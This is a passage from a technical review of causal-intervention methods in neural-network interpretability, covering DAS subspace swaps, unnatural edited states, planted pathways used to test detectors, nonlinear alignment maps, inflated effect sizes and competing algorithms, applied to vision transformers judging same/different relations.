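However, this calculation depends on the vector's length. The swap formula assumes a length of 1, but (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45. Rescaling it to length 1 changes the hidden state to (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output to 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so the third unit passes. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling should widen the gap, but here it closes the gap. The misleading direction also passes the rescaled check, because the network has only one output, which depends on the hidden state along only one direction. The check therefore can't separate the two cases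 in this network, though the example doesn't show that it rejects genuine representations.

The reply's objection to the experiments is stronger. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find anything. They point out that a large percentage fall in the logit difference can be trivial. For example, if the probability of "Mary" drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50% but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued in the original paper that several components often share a task, so one that consistently provides half the shift is important. In GPT-2 the average logit difference is about 3.5, so a fall of 46.7% is far from trivial.

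Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Makelov and colleagues learned a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on that same pair. Such a direction may simply return the source's answer, and there is no reason to expect it to work for other facts.

The two groups agree on most of the evidence. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on names, swaps succeeded about 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. Both groups recommend testing on new examples, and neither treats the MLP direction as a good explanation of how GPT-2 orders the names.

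Wu et al. and Makelov et al. still disagree about what the direction is. The MLP might contain two signals about the order of the names that cancel on ordinary sentences, and the swap might separate them. Similarly, Wu et al. rewrite the small network as $x - x + x$, which copies its input in two different ways. Makelov et al. consider cancelling signals unlikely, because the same explanation would have to apply to nearly every MLP between the two groups of heads. The result with random weights supports their view, since training can't have put a pair of signals there.

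For a claim about causal role, swapping the whole MLP's state matters more than what the direction is called. When the names change places in an ordinary sentence, the MLP's whole state changes, and the net effect is slightly the wrong way. The single direction doesn't explain how the model gets its answer, whatever it can do in isolation.

### States that no input produces

After the swap in the small network, the second unit has a value of 2, which no input can give it. Grant, Han and colleagues show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that swaps often create unnatural states, even when both original states are natural.

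Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius 5 centred on the origin, with the source state at (5, 0) and the base state at (0, 5). Copying the first coordinate from the source into the base gives (5, 5), which is $\sqrt{50} \approx 7.1$ from the centre and therefore not a natural state. Among convex shapes, which have no holes or dents, only a box with sides parallel to the axes contains the result of every such swap between natural states.

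Grant and colleagues also found that three methods moved language models' states away from their natural distribution: adding a difference of averages, swapping subspaces with DAS, and replacing states with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder (a network that represents each state with a few active features).

Some of these shifts are harmless. The change may lie in directions that don't affect the later layers, or the later layers may use only the sign of a score, so scores of 2 and 5 have the same effect. The paper calls a shift pernicious if it activates a pathway that is inactive on natural inputs. Whether a shift counts as harmless or pernicious depends on what the researcher is claiming. A researcher who only wants to control the output may not mind a hidden pathway, but it undermines a claim about how the model normally works.

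A small example has two classes, A and B, with two kinds of input in each. Three hidden units pass on only positive values, and the network answers "A" if their total is above 0. To change the answer to "A", the researcher adds the difference between the class averages to the class B states.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
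| Class A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first kind, after the edit | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second kind, after the edit | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits succeed, so a success rate would count them equally. But the first works entirely through unit 3, which no natural input activates, while the second works through a unit the model normally uses to identify class A.

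An unnatural state can also have an effect that appears only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third answer, "C", that depends on a separate context value. Without the edit, the network answers "C" only if this value exceeds a threshold, which is 1.25 or higher depending on the input. After the first edit, the threshold is 0.75. A researcher who tested only low context values would see the expected answer every time.

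To keep edited states closer to natural ones, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS. For each swap, they average natural states that have the properties the edited state should have. If the swap should make an orange star brown, for example, the target would be the average token of real brown stars. With $\hat h$ as the edited state and $h_{CL}$ as this average, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat h - h_{CL}\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h_{CL}).$$

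The penalty falls as the two vectors get closer and point in more similar directions. In the language model Alpaca, a small weight on the penalty reduced the shift without lowering interchange accuracy. In an artificial task, a version applied only to the relevant subspaces cut the measured shift from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned directions transferred better to classes absent from the search. The penalty does not distinguish between harmless and pernicious shifts, and according to the paper, a smaller shift does not rule out a hidden pathway.

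### Planting pathways to test the detectors

In an ordinary network, nobody knows which successful edits used a hidden pathway, so a detector's results can't be checked against known answers. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) created known cases by adding hidden pathways to four language models: GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models had to choose between "he" and "she" after openings such as "The king from Paris said that", or between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet".

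Each planted unit measures the input to a later MLP along some direction and becomes active only above a threshold. Liu and Chen set the threshold slightly above the largest value measured on any of their prompts, so the models' ordinary answers did not change. After each intervention, they switched the planted units off. If a successful edit then lost its effect on the answer, it had worked through the planted units instead of the model's normal pathway.

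On the gender task, successful edits that used the wrong mechanism usually produced states closer to natural ones than genuine edits did. Measuring an edited state's distance from natural states therefore detected these cases worse than chance. The AUROC was 0.21 to 0.46, where chance is 0.5, across two measures: distance to the nearest natural state and distance from a flat surface fitted to nearby natural states. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can alter the answer through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often requires a larger one.

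Other measures were inconsistent. Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much natural states vary in each direction, ranged from 0.28 to 0.82 across models and tasks. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, uses this distance to flag unusual states and calls them pernicious if they also have a large effect on the output. The effect-size condition helps little among successful edits, because genuine successes also have large effects. Grant and colleagues proposed a test that adds the unnatural part of an edited state to natural states and checks the effect on the output. This measure ranged from 0.23 to 0.87.

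Liu and Chen's own detector looks at the layers after the edit. For each MLP neuron, they record the range of values in ordinary runs that give the same answer as the edited run. They then repeat the edited run while clamping every neuron to its range, and measure how much of the preference for that answer disappears:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\max(0,\ \text{margin before clamping} - \text{margin after clamping})}{\text{typical margin on ordinary inputs}}.$$

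If the margin in favour of "she" is 4 in an edited run and falls to 1 with clamping, and the typical margin is 3, the score is (4 − 1)/3 = 1. This means that activity outside the normal range contributes the equivalent of one typical margin to the edited run's result.

The table shows the range of AUROC across the four models on the gender task. For the last column, Liu and Chen first moved each layer's activity onto a surface fitted to similar natural activity, then clamped it.

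| Planted pathway | Distance to nearest natural state | Clamping | Local projection and clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| New units, normally silent | 0.21–0.38 | 0.83–0.89 | 0.82–0.88 |
| One existing neuron pushed out of range | 0.25–0.40 | 0.87–0.94 | 0.85–0.91 |
| 64 existing neurons pushed out of range | 0.31–0.44 | 0.82–0.94 | 0.82–0.93 |
| 128 neurons, each kept within its range | 0.25–0.46 | 0.39–0.70 | 0.48–0.85 |

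Clamping detects the first three kinds of pathway well because it removes the unusual activity they produce. In the fourth kind, each neuron has an ordinary value, but the combination of values is abnormal. Local projection detected some of these cases in the Pythia models, but no detector was reliable on the gender task in Qwen2.5-7B.

DAS also tended to find the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen ran the search on models with one of the first three kinds, most of the effect came from the planted units in 81% to 100% of its successes on the gender task. On the choice between "is" and "are", the share ranged from under 1% in GPT-2 to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-2 has a strong signal of its own for that task, so the search was less likely to use the planted units.

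Pushing a representation beyond its natural range can also activate a hidden pathway, even if the search for a direction never encountered that pathway. Liu and Chen learned directions before they planted the pathways, then applied them at up to four times the usual strength. In 31% to 77% of the resulting successes on the gender task, the first three kinds of pathway supplied most of the effect.

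In GPT-2, penalizing unnatural activity in later layers cut the share of successes that ran through planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%. The success rate on the gender task fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty did not correct searches that Liu and Chen had prevented from using the model's genuine signal. Those searches succeeded less often, and almost all of their successes ran through the planted units.

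These experiments show what happens when a convenient hidden pathway exists, but they don't measure how often one exists. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on out-of-range activity. The exception was a set of restricted searches in Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of successes on "is" and "are" showed this warning sign. Those searches excluded the direction DAS had already found and the one or four directions in which the states varied most. In Pythia-6.9B, similar searches that excluded only one main direction of variation succeeded 2,232 times, and none of those successes showed the warning sign. This suggests that the genuine signal extends beyond the directions a first search finds.

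The low rates are reassuring only about pathways that push individual neurons out of range. Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to the planted pathways and caught 80% to 94% of the cases in which individual neurons were pushed out of range, but at most 2.6% of the cases in which every neuron stayed in range. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last word, so it would miss a pathway through attention or another position.

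### Applying the checks to patch tokens

All this evidence comes from language models and small artificial networks, so the rates don't carry over to vision transformers. The same geometry still applies because patch tokens are also vectors in a residual stream that later layers take as input.

Lepori and colleagues cite the dispute over DAS as their reason for applying it to the residual stream. This choice guards against the problem in GPT-2's MLP, where the swap created a second signal inside the MLP while the real signal travelled around it in the residual stream. When a researcher edits a token's whole residual stream, or a subspace of it, nothing computed earlier at that token can bypass the edited state.

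The protection applies only to the edited tokens. Information about an object may already have reached the background, the other object or the summary token, and later layers can still use those copies. Editing the residual stream also doesn't prevent an unnatural state from activating a normally unused pathway in a later layer. Liu and Chen made all their edits in the residual stream, and DAS still found the planted pathways.

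Every coloured shape appears in every colour, so swapping a colour can't create a combination of shape and colour that never occurs in the images, as it might if all the stars were red. But a token can also contain information about the other object. If attention has already marked an orange star as different from the brown star beside it, making the orange star brown without changing that mark produces a state that no image would. This is less likely in the earliest layers, where each object's tokens attend mostly to one another.

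The invented colours and shapes are harder to interpret because the summed vectors that worked best can lie well outside the natural range. The network's answers show that its later layers can respond correctly to these vectors, but they may not do so by comparing colours in the ordinary way.

Clamping could test this, with some changes. The researcher would have to record each neuron's range separately for the object tokens, the background tokens and the summary token, because a value that is normal for one may be abnormal for another. In RMTS, the ranges should also depend on which pairs match. The answer "same" covers images in which both pairs match and images in which neither does, and mixing the two would widen the ranges and could hide an abnormal state.

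Synthetic images also allow a comparison that is harder to make with text. For each swap, the researcher can draw the image that the edited state is meant to imitate, such as one with two brown stars, and run the network on it. Neurons that are active after the swap but inactive for the drawn image may belong to a hidden pathway. The researcher can then set only those neurons to their values from the drawn image and check whether the swap still works. Setting all the neurons this way would be useless because it would reproduce the network's answer for the drawn image.

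Swapping whole states is the easiest check to borrow from Makelov and colleagues. To test a colour swap, the researcher would copy all four tokens of a brown star from a source image where it occupies the same place as the base's orange star. Since only the colour differs, this should change the answer to "same" at any layer where swapping the colour subspace appears to do so. For the judgment in RMTS, the researcher would replace all the tokens of a matching pair with those of a non-matching pair from another image. If adding the probe's direction changed the answer at layer 5 but replacing the whole pair did not, the added direction would probably be acting through a pathway that the pair's ordinary tokens do not use.

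## How a learned search can exaggerate or invent a causal role

DAS adjusts an edit to the network's states until the network's outputs match a hypothesis's predictions, so a high score depends on the search as well as the network. Even in a network with no hidden pathway, the search can exaggerate a representation's importance or appear to find a variable that the network does not compute. The risk depends on how freely the search can change the network's states, what its training objective rewards, and which swaps the researcher tests.

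### A map that carries out the algorithm itself

DAS rotates a state, swaps some of the rotated numbers and rotates the result back. A more general version replaces the rotation with any invertible function $\phi$, called an alignment map:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big[(1-m)\odot \phi(h_{\text{base}}) + m\odot \phi(h_{\text{source}})\big].$$

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if $\phi$ can be any such function, then some map gives a perfect interchange score for any algorithm that solves the task. The theorem has five assumptions:

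1. The possible inputs are countable, as digital images are.
2. At every layer, different inputs produce different states.
3. At every layer, each possible output has states that lead to it.
4. The algorithm fits into the network. Each variable gets a neuron of its own, in an order that matches the algorithm's steps, and every layer has at least one neuron to spare.
5. The network solves the task.

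The second assumption allows the map to work like a lookup table. Since every image has its own state, the map can identify the image from its state. It can then put the left object's colour in one coordinate and a record of the image in the others. Suppose base image 17 shows an orange star beside a brown star, and the researcher copies "brown" from another image into the colour coordinate. The coordinates now contain "brown" and "image 17", and $\phi^{-1}$ can map this combination to any state from which the later layers answer "same". The table then encodes the result of comparing the two stars, and the network only has to turn a suitable state into an answer. A different table would produce the answers of a different algorithm.

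This argument applies to the state of a whole layer. A single object token in an early layer does not identify the entire image, so the theorem does not directly cover searches limited to such tokens.

The theorem also doesn't establish whether a search would find the map. Sutter and colleagues tested this separately, using a small network trained on the symbolic version of RMTS. Interchange accuracy for the equality judgments fell substantially at the third layer with linear maps but stayed nearly perfect at every layer with a flexible nonlinear map, so the judgments' apparent location depended on the map. In an untrained copy of the network, the most complex map still scored above 80%, where chance is 50%.

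They found the same in language models that had to choose which of two names completes a sentence. Nonlinear maps reached nearly perfect scores in untrained models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Untrained networks don't solve the task, so the theorem does not apply to them. The experiments show that a learned map can supply a computation the network lacks and still pass a test on new examples, which is more worrying in practice than the theorem.

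Some maps are hard to learn even though the theorem guarantees they exist. For the rival algorithm that keeps the identity of the first object, the score stayed near 50% with every type of map. The nonlinear map had enough capacity to memorise 1,000 training swaps, fitting over 99% of them, but not to learn a general rule. When it was trained on 1.28 million swaps, it could not exceed 55% even on its own training data.

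### What a restriction to linear maps assumes

The theorem fails if the map has to be linear, because a rotation can't act as a lookup table for images. But a search limited to linear maps can miss a variable that the network uses if the network doesn't store it along fixed directions.

Suppose a later layer reads colour from the product of a token's two numbers. It could do so in the tomato example, where red tokens were (1, 1) or (−1, −1) and green ones were (1, −1) or (−1, 1). To turn the red token (1, 1) green, a researcher might copy the second number from a green token. This works if the green token is (1, −1), but if it is (−1, 1), the result is still (1, 1), which is red. Copying the first number instead fails when the green token is (1, −1), and no other single direction works for both green tokens. If a nonlinear map gave the product its own coordinate, copying that coordinate would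 work every time.

Nobody has a principled rule for choosing between a linear map, which can miss real variables, and a more flexible one, which can find variables the model doesn't have. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. It extends the dispute over how powerful probes should be to interventions. In the largest language model they tested, the linear map's score rose during training roughly in step with the model's accuracy, which is a reason to trust it more than the nonlinear map. But the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so it too may have learned part of the task.

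Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) reply to the theorem in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They accept it and compare it to an old argument in philosophy that a loose definition of "implementing a computation" makes every such claim trivial. They even grant that a network implements any algorithm for which a suitable map exists, since the map lets a researcher control the output as the algorithm predicts. But they argue that implementation in this weak sense explains little, because a good explanation should also predict what happens with new inputs.

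Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a child who can judge whether two pairs show the same relation when one pair consists of shapes and the other of faces. If the child has a general representation of "these two match", it should also work for a pair of arrows, whereas a lookup table built from shapes and faces has no entry for arrows. They suggest that linear maps may generalize better to new cases because such maps stay closer to the way networks encode information, though they expect that some networks will need other maps.

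It is unclear how often networks encode variables nonlinearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no variable that a pretrained large language model encodes this way. Sutter and colleagues cite one, the days of the week, which lie on a circle. Part of this disagreement is over what "nonlinear" means. A circle needs two dimensions, but it fits inside a linear subspace, and DAS can swap a two-dimensional subspace as easily as a single direction.

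The test on new inputs seems to separate real variables from invented ones. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, the map for an untrained language model failed, while the map for the trained model worked well. They report only the failure in their main text and specify in an appendix that it applies only to the untrained model.

A study of objects should therefore repeat the whole search in an untrained vision transformer, with the same kind of map and the same number of swaps. This matters for linear maps too, because linear searches in untrained networks have sometimes scored above chance. Lepori and colleagues included a network without pretraining, but they had trained it to judge sameness, so it doesn't show how well the search would score in an untrained network. Because they used 16 colours, the colour subspace could also be learned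 from swaps of 12 colours and its accuracy measured on the other four, as in the test with names.

### Parts that have a larger effect than the whole

A linear search can still exaggerate how much a representation contributes. Tanyel and Ayvaz noticed that swapping a learned part of a state often changes a language model's output more than swapping the entire state, even though the entire state includes that part.

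They measure the output by the model's score for the source's answer minus its score for the base's answer. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the source and base states, and let $w$ describe how much the output changes per unit of movement in each direction. To first order, which means treating the later layers as if they responded in proportion to the edit, swapping the subspace $P$ has the effect

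$$e(P) \approx w \cdot PP^\top\Delta.$$

If perpendicular subspaces together make up the whole state, the effects of swapping each one add up to the effect of swapping the whole state. Swapping one subspace can therefore have a larger effect than swapping the whole state only if swapping the rest shifts the output in the opposite direction.

Suppose the source differs from the base by 1 along each of two perpendicular directions, so $\Delta = (1, 1)$. Moving one unit along the first direction raises the score for "same" by 3, and moving one unit along the second lowers it by 2, so $w = (3, -2)$. Copying only the first direction changes the score by +3, copying only the second changes it by −2, and copying the whole state changes it by +1. The first edit does raise the network's output by 3, but the source image changes both coordinates together, so the full difference ordinarily raises the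 score by only 1.

A search that earns more for a larger effect will choose the helpful direction and then tilt it slightly, because the best single direction gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(w\cdot\Delta + \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \sqrt{13}\times\sqrt{2}\big) \approx 3.05.$$

The network doesn't even need an opposing signal for this to happen, as the second and third rows of the table illustrate.

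| Difference between source and base, $\Delta$ | Output change per unit, $w$ | Whole state | Best single direction | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (3, −2) | 1 | 3.05 | −2.05 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.21 | −0.21 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

In the second row, the images differ only in the first number. The best direction is tilted towards the second number, so swapping along it also changes that number, even though it is the same in both images. Swapping everything else moves it back. In the third row, swapping the whole state has no effect, yet swapping along a diagonal direction still appears to have one. This is the same pattern as the dormant pathway in the previous section.

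### Changing only the objective

DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a higher probability for the predicted answer even after the edit's effect has exceeded that of the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested whether this objective causes the excess in 14 language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters.

The researchers first tested the last state before the output. All the model's information about the input reaches the answer through this state, so swapping the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. Learned directions had a larger effect than this in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and the effect was typically about two to three times as large. The researchers then replaced cross-entropy with an objective that penalises any departure from the effect of replacing the input. From the same random starting points, the learned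 directions typically ended with an effect within about 3% of that target.

In six of the smaller models, DAS trained with cross-entropy had a larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At 4,300 places it changed the output although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the input. Changing the objective helped here too, but only when the target was the effect of whole-state patching at the same place, which the search then came close to matching. When the target was the effect of replacing the whole input, the search still found too large an effect, because a single place normally carries only part of that effect.

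In one of their examples, the writer of a film review calls the film sweet and says they cherished it. The source run uses a negative review. At the word "cherished" in layer 10 of a small Qwen model, the learned direction produced 86% of the effect of replacing the entire review, while copying the whole state at that word produced about 10%. Most of the learned effect disappeared when the researchers prevented the edit from changing where later layers attend. The edit had raised the last word's attention to "cherished", which the ordinary difference between the reviews hardly did.

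Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a check for any learned effect:

1. Swap the whole state at the same place, both alone and together with one other group of tokens in the layer, and keep whichever gives the place the larger contribution.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the search.
3. If the reference is not clearly above zero, do not treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses that place.

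They also recommend repeating the edit with attention frozen, to see how much of its effect depends on changes in attention. Running the search on an untrained network can't replace this check, because it shows what the search can do in a different network and doesn't measure how much the trained network contributes at a particular place.

A ratio above 1 does not prove that the direction is wrong. In GPT-2, the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accepted as faithful also had a larger effect than the whole state. The check measures only the size of an effect, so a direction with a ratio of 1 may still not represent the intended variable. The check can also miss information that the network carries through three or more groups of tokens together.

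All of these experiments use language models, so the size of the excess in vision transformers is unknown. But the first-order calculation does not depend on text, and Lepori and colleagues also trained their swaps to raise the probability of the predicted answer. They reported the share of answers that changed, which can hide an excess. Swapping the colour subspace and swapping the whole object both score 100% when they reverse every answer, even if one shifts the network's preference three times as far as the other.

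To apply the check to a colour swap, a researcher would use the whole-token swap from the previous section with a source image that differs from the base only in the object's colour, and record both the final answer and the change in the network's relative scores for "same" and "different". Copying every token at a layer, including the summary token, must reproduce the source image's answer, so the researcher can measure the total effect by running the network normally on each image. The researcher can then compare that total with the effects of copying the object's whole tokens and of copying the learned colour subspace.

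### Different algorithms that pass the same swaps

Even if the search is modest and the effect is the right size, the successful swaps may fit more than one algorithm. For example, suppose a network judges whether two objects, each red or blue, are the same colour. It could read the left object's colour and compare it with the right object's, or it could count the red objects and answer "same" if the number is even. Both algorithms give the right answer for all four colour combinations.

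A researcher finds a state that seems to hold the left object's colour and tests it with images in which the right object is always red. These images contain two red objects if the left object is red and one if it is blue. Swapping the state therefore gives the same result whether it holds the left object's colour or the number of red objects.

| Base (left, right) | Source (left, right) | Prediction if the state holds the left colour | Prediction if the state holds the count |
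|---|---|---|---|
| Red, red | Blue, red | Different | Different |
| Blue, red | Red, red | Same | Same |
| Red, red | Blue, blue | Different | Same |
| Blue, red | Red, blue | Same | Different |

The last two rows use a source with a blue object on the right, and the predictions differ. In the third row, copying the colour gives a blue object beside a red one, while copying the count gives zero red objects, which is an even number. No number of swaps like those in the first two rows would have revealed this difference.

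Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined how common such ambiguity is in networks small enough to search thoroughly. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute whether two binary inputs differ. They tested only two candidate algorithms, and both achieved perfect interchange accuracy. Across the two, they found 159 ways to assign variables to neurons that achieved this score, not counting those that only narrowed the range of values another assignment covered.

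They then repeated the search with other logical tasks, random starting points and network sizes. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment. The median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 in the smallest networks to 3,700 in the largest, which had only five neurons per hidden layer. Networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer, perhaps because they had less spare capacity.

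The totals make some of this ambiguity look more serious than it is. When a signal passes from one layer to the next, swaps may succeed in both layers, and the two results need not conflict. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise notes that the same network and algorithm can have several valid alignments. Perfect scores for two different algorithms are harder to dismiss, because the algorithms are different accounts of what the network computes.

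*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even when a network and an algorithm agree under every corresponding intervention, this agreement does not establish which part of the network represents which variable. Establishing this requires a further condition that assigns separate parts of the network to separate variables.

Méloux and colleagues note that several explanations may be equally useful to someone who only wants to predict or control the output, just as physicists can choose between two formulations of classical mechanics. If the aim is to find out how the network works, they suggest stricter tests, such as requiring a causal reason for leaving any component out of the explanation. In their experiments, choosing the simplest candidate still left more than one explanation. The networks were tiny and the tasks were toy problems, so the results don't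 show how many algorithms would fit a vision transformer. But a larger network has more places to search, so there is little reason to assume that the ambiguity disappears.

The control here is to test the hypothesised algorithm against a rival. The researcher should write down the rival before choosing the images, so that the images allow swaps for which the two algorithms predict different outputs. For sameness judgments, the candidate algorithms might store one object's identity, both objects' identities or the finished comparison. It also helps to report results separately for swaps where the predictions match and swaps where they differ. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) uses swaps between pairs of inputs to separate the inputs on which a hypothesised algorithm holds from those on which it fails, a division that a single average would hide.

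### Sufficiency, necessity, mediation and representation

Saying that a state "plays a causal role" can mean several things, and a single successful swap supports only the weakest.

| Claim | Main test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the state here is sufficient to change the answer | Swap a learned part of the state | The ordinary state may never have this effect |
| The network needs the state | Remove it and compare the damage with that of equally large edits | Copies may hide the need, or the edit may remove something else |
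| The state mediates the ordinary effect of the property | Copy the whole state from an image that differs only in that property | The state may encode a different variable that changes with the property |
| The state represents this variable | Test rival algorithms, unseen combinations and the network's own mistakes | Algorithms and images that nobody has tested |

Changing a feature can be sufficient to change a network's answer even when the network doesn't need that feature, and a network can need a feature even when changing it isn't sufficient to change the answer. The tomato network accepted either a red colour or a missing stem, so adding red was sufficient to change its answer, but it did not need colour when every ripe tomato had lost its stem. A network may need the tokens of both objects to compare them, although changing the tokens of one object often doesn't change the answer.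 For example, turning a red star green when it is beside a blue star doesn't create a match.

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of the effect of an ordinary image change passes through a given part of the network. Copying that part's whole state from the changed image gives this indirect effect. If changing a star from orange to brown shifts the network's preference towards "same" by 4, and copying only the star's tokens shifts it by 3, those tokens can carry most of the effect. The remaining 1 may travel through the background or the summary token, or it may depend on the star's tokens and these other routes together. A learned direction that shifts the preference by 6 shows that a larger change is possible, but it does not increase the share that the tokens ordinarily carry.

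Geiger, Harding and Icard use three criteria from earlier philosophical work to decide whether a state represents a property: the state must contain information about the property, the system must use that information to perform the task, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent the property. Whether a state meets the second criterion depends on which interventions count. One circuit they describe for the RMTS task computes whether the first pair matches, but computes the final answer from all four objects without using that result. A probe could perfectly decode the result for the first pair, yet replacing that result alone would leave the answer unchanged. Geiger, Harding and Icard still regard the criterion as met, because a more elaborate intervention, which also rewrites how the circuit computes the answer, makes it behave like an algorithm that compares the results for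 the two pairs. But they accept that describing the circuit this way may not explain its success well.

Because a representation must be capable of being wrong, the model's errors offer a further test, which the reported experiments on vision transformers do not include. The fine-tuned CLIP model answered 98.3% of the 6,400 RMTS test images correctly, leaving about 109 errors. For each error, a researcher could check whether the probe at layer 5 misclassifies one of the pairs. If it does, and correcting that judgment also corrects the answer, the model has probably misrepresented the pair and used the mistaken judgment. If the probe classifies both pairs correctly, the error more likely arises when the model compares the two judgments, or in a route that does not depend on them. The researcher should fit the probe without these images and also make the same kind of edit on images that the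 model answers correctly, where changing a judgment should cause an error.
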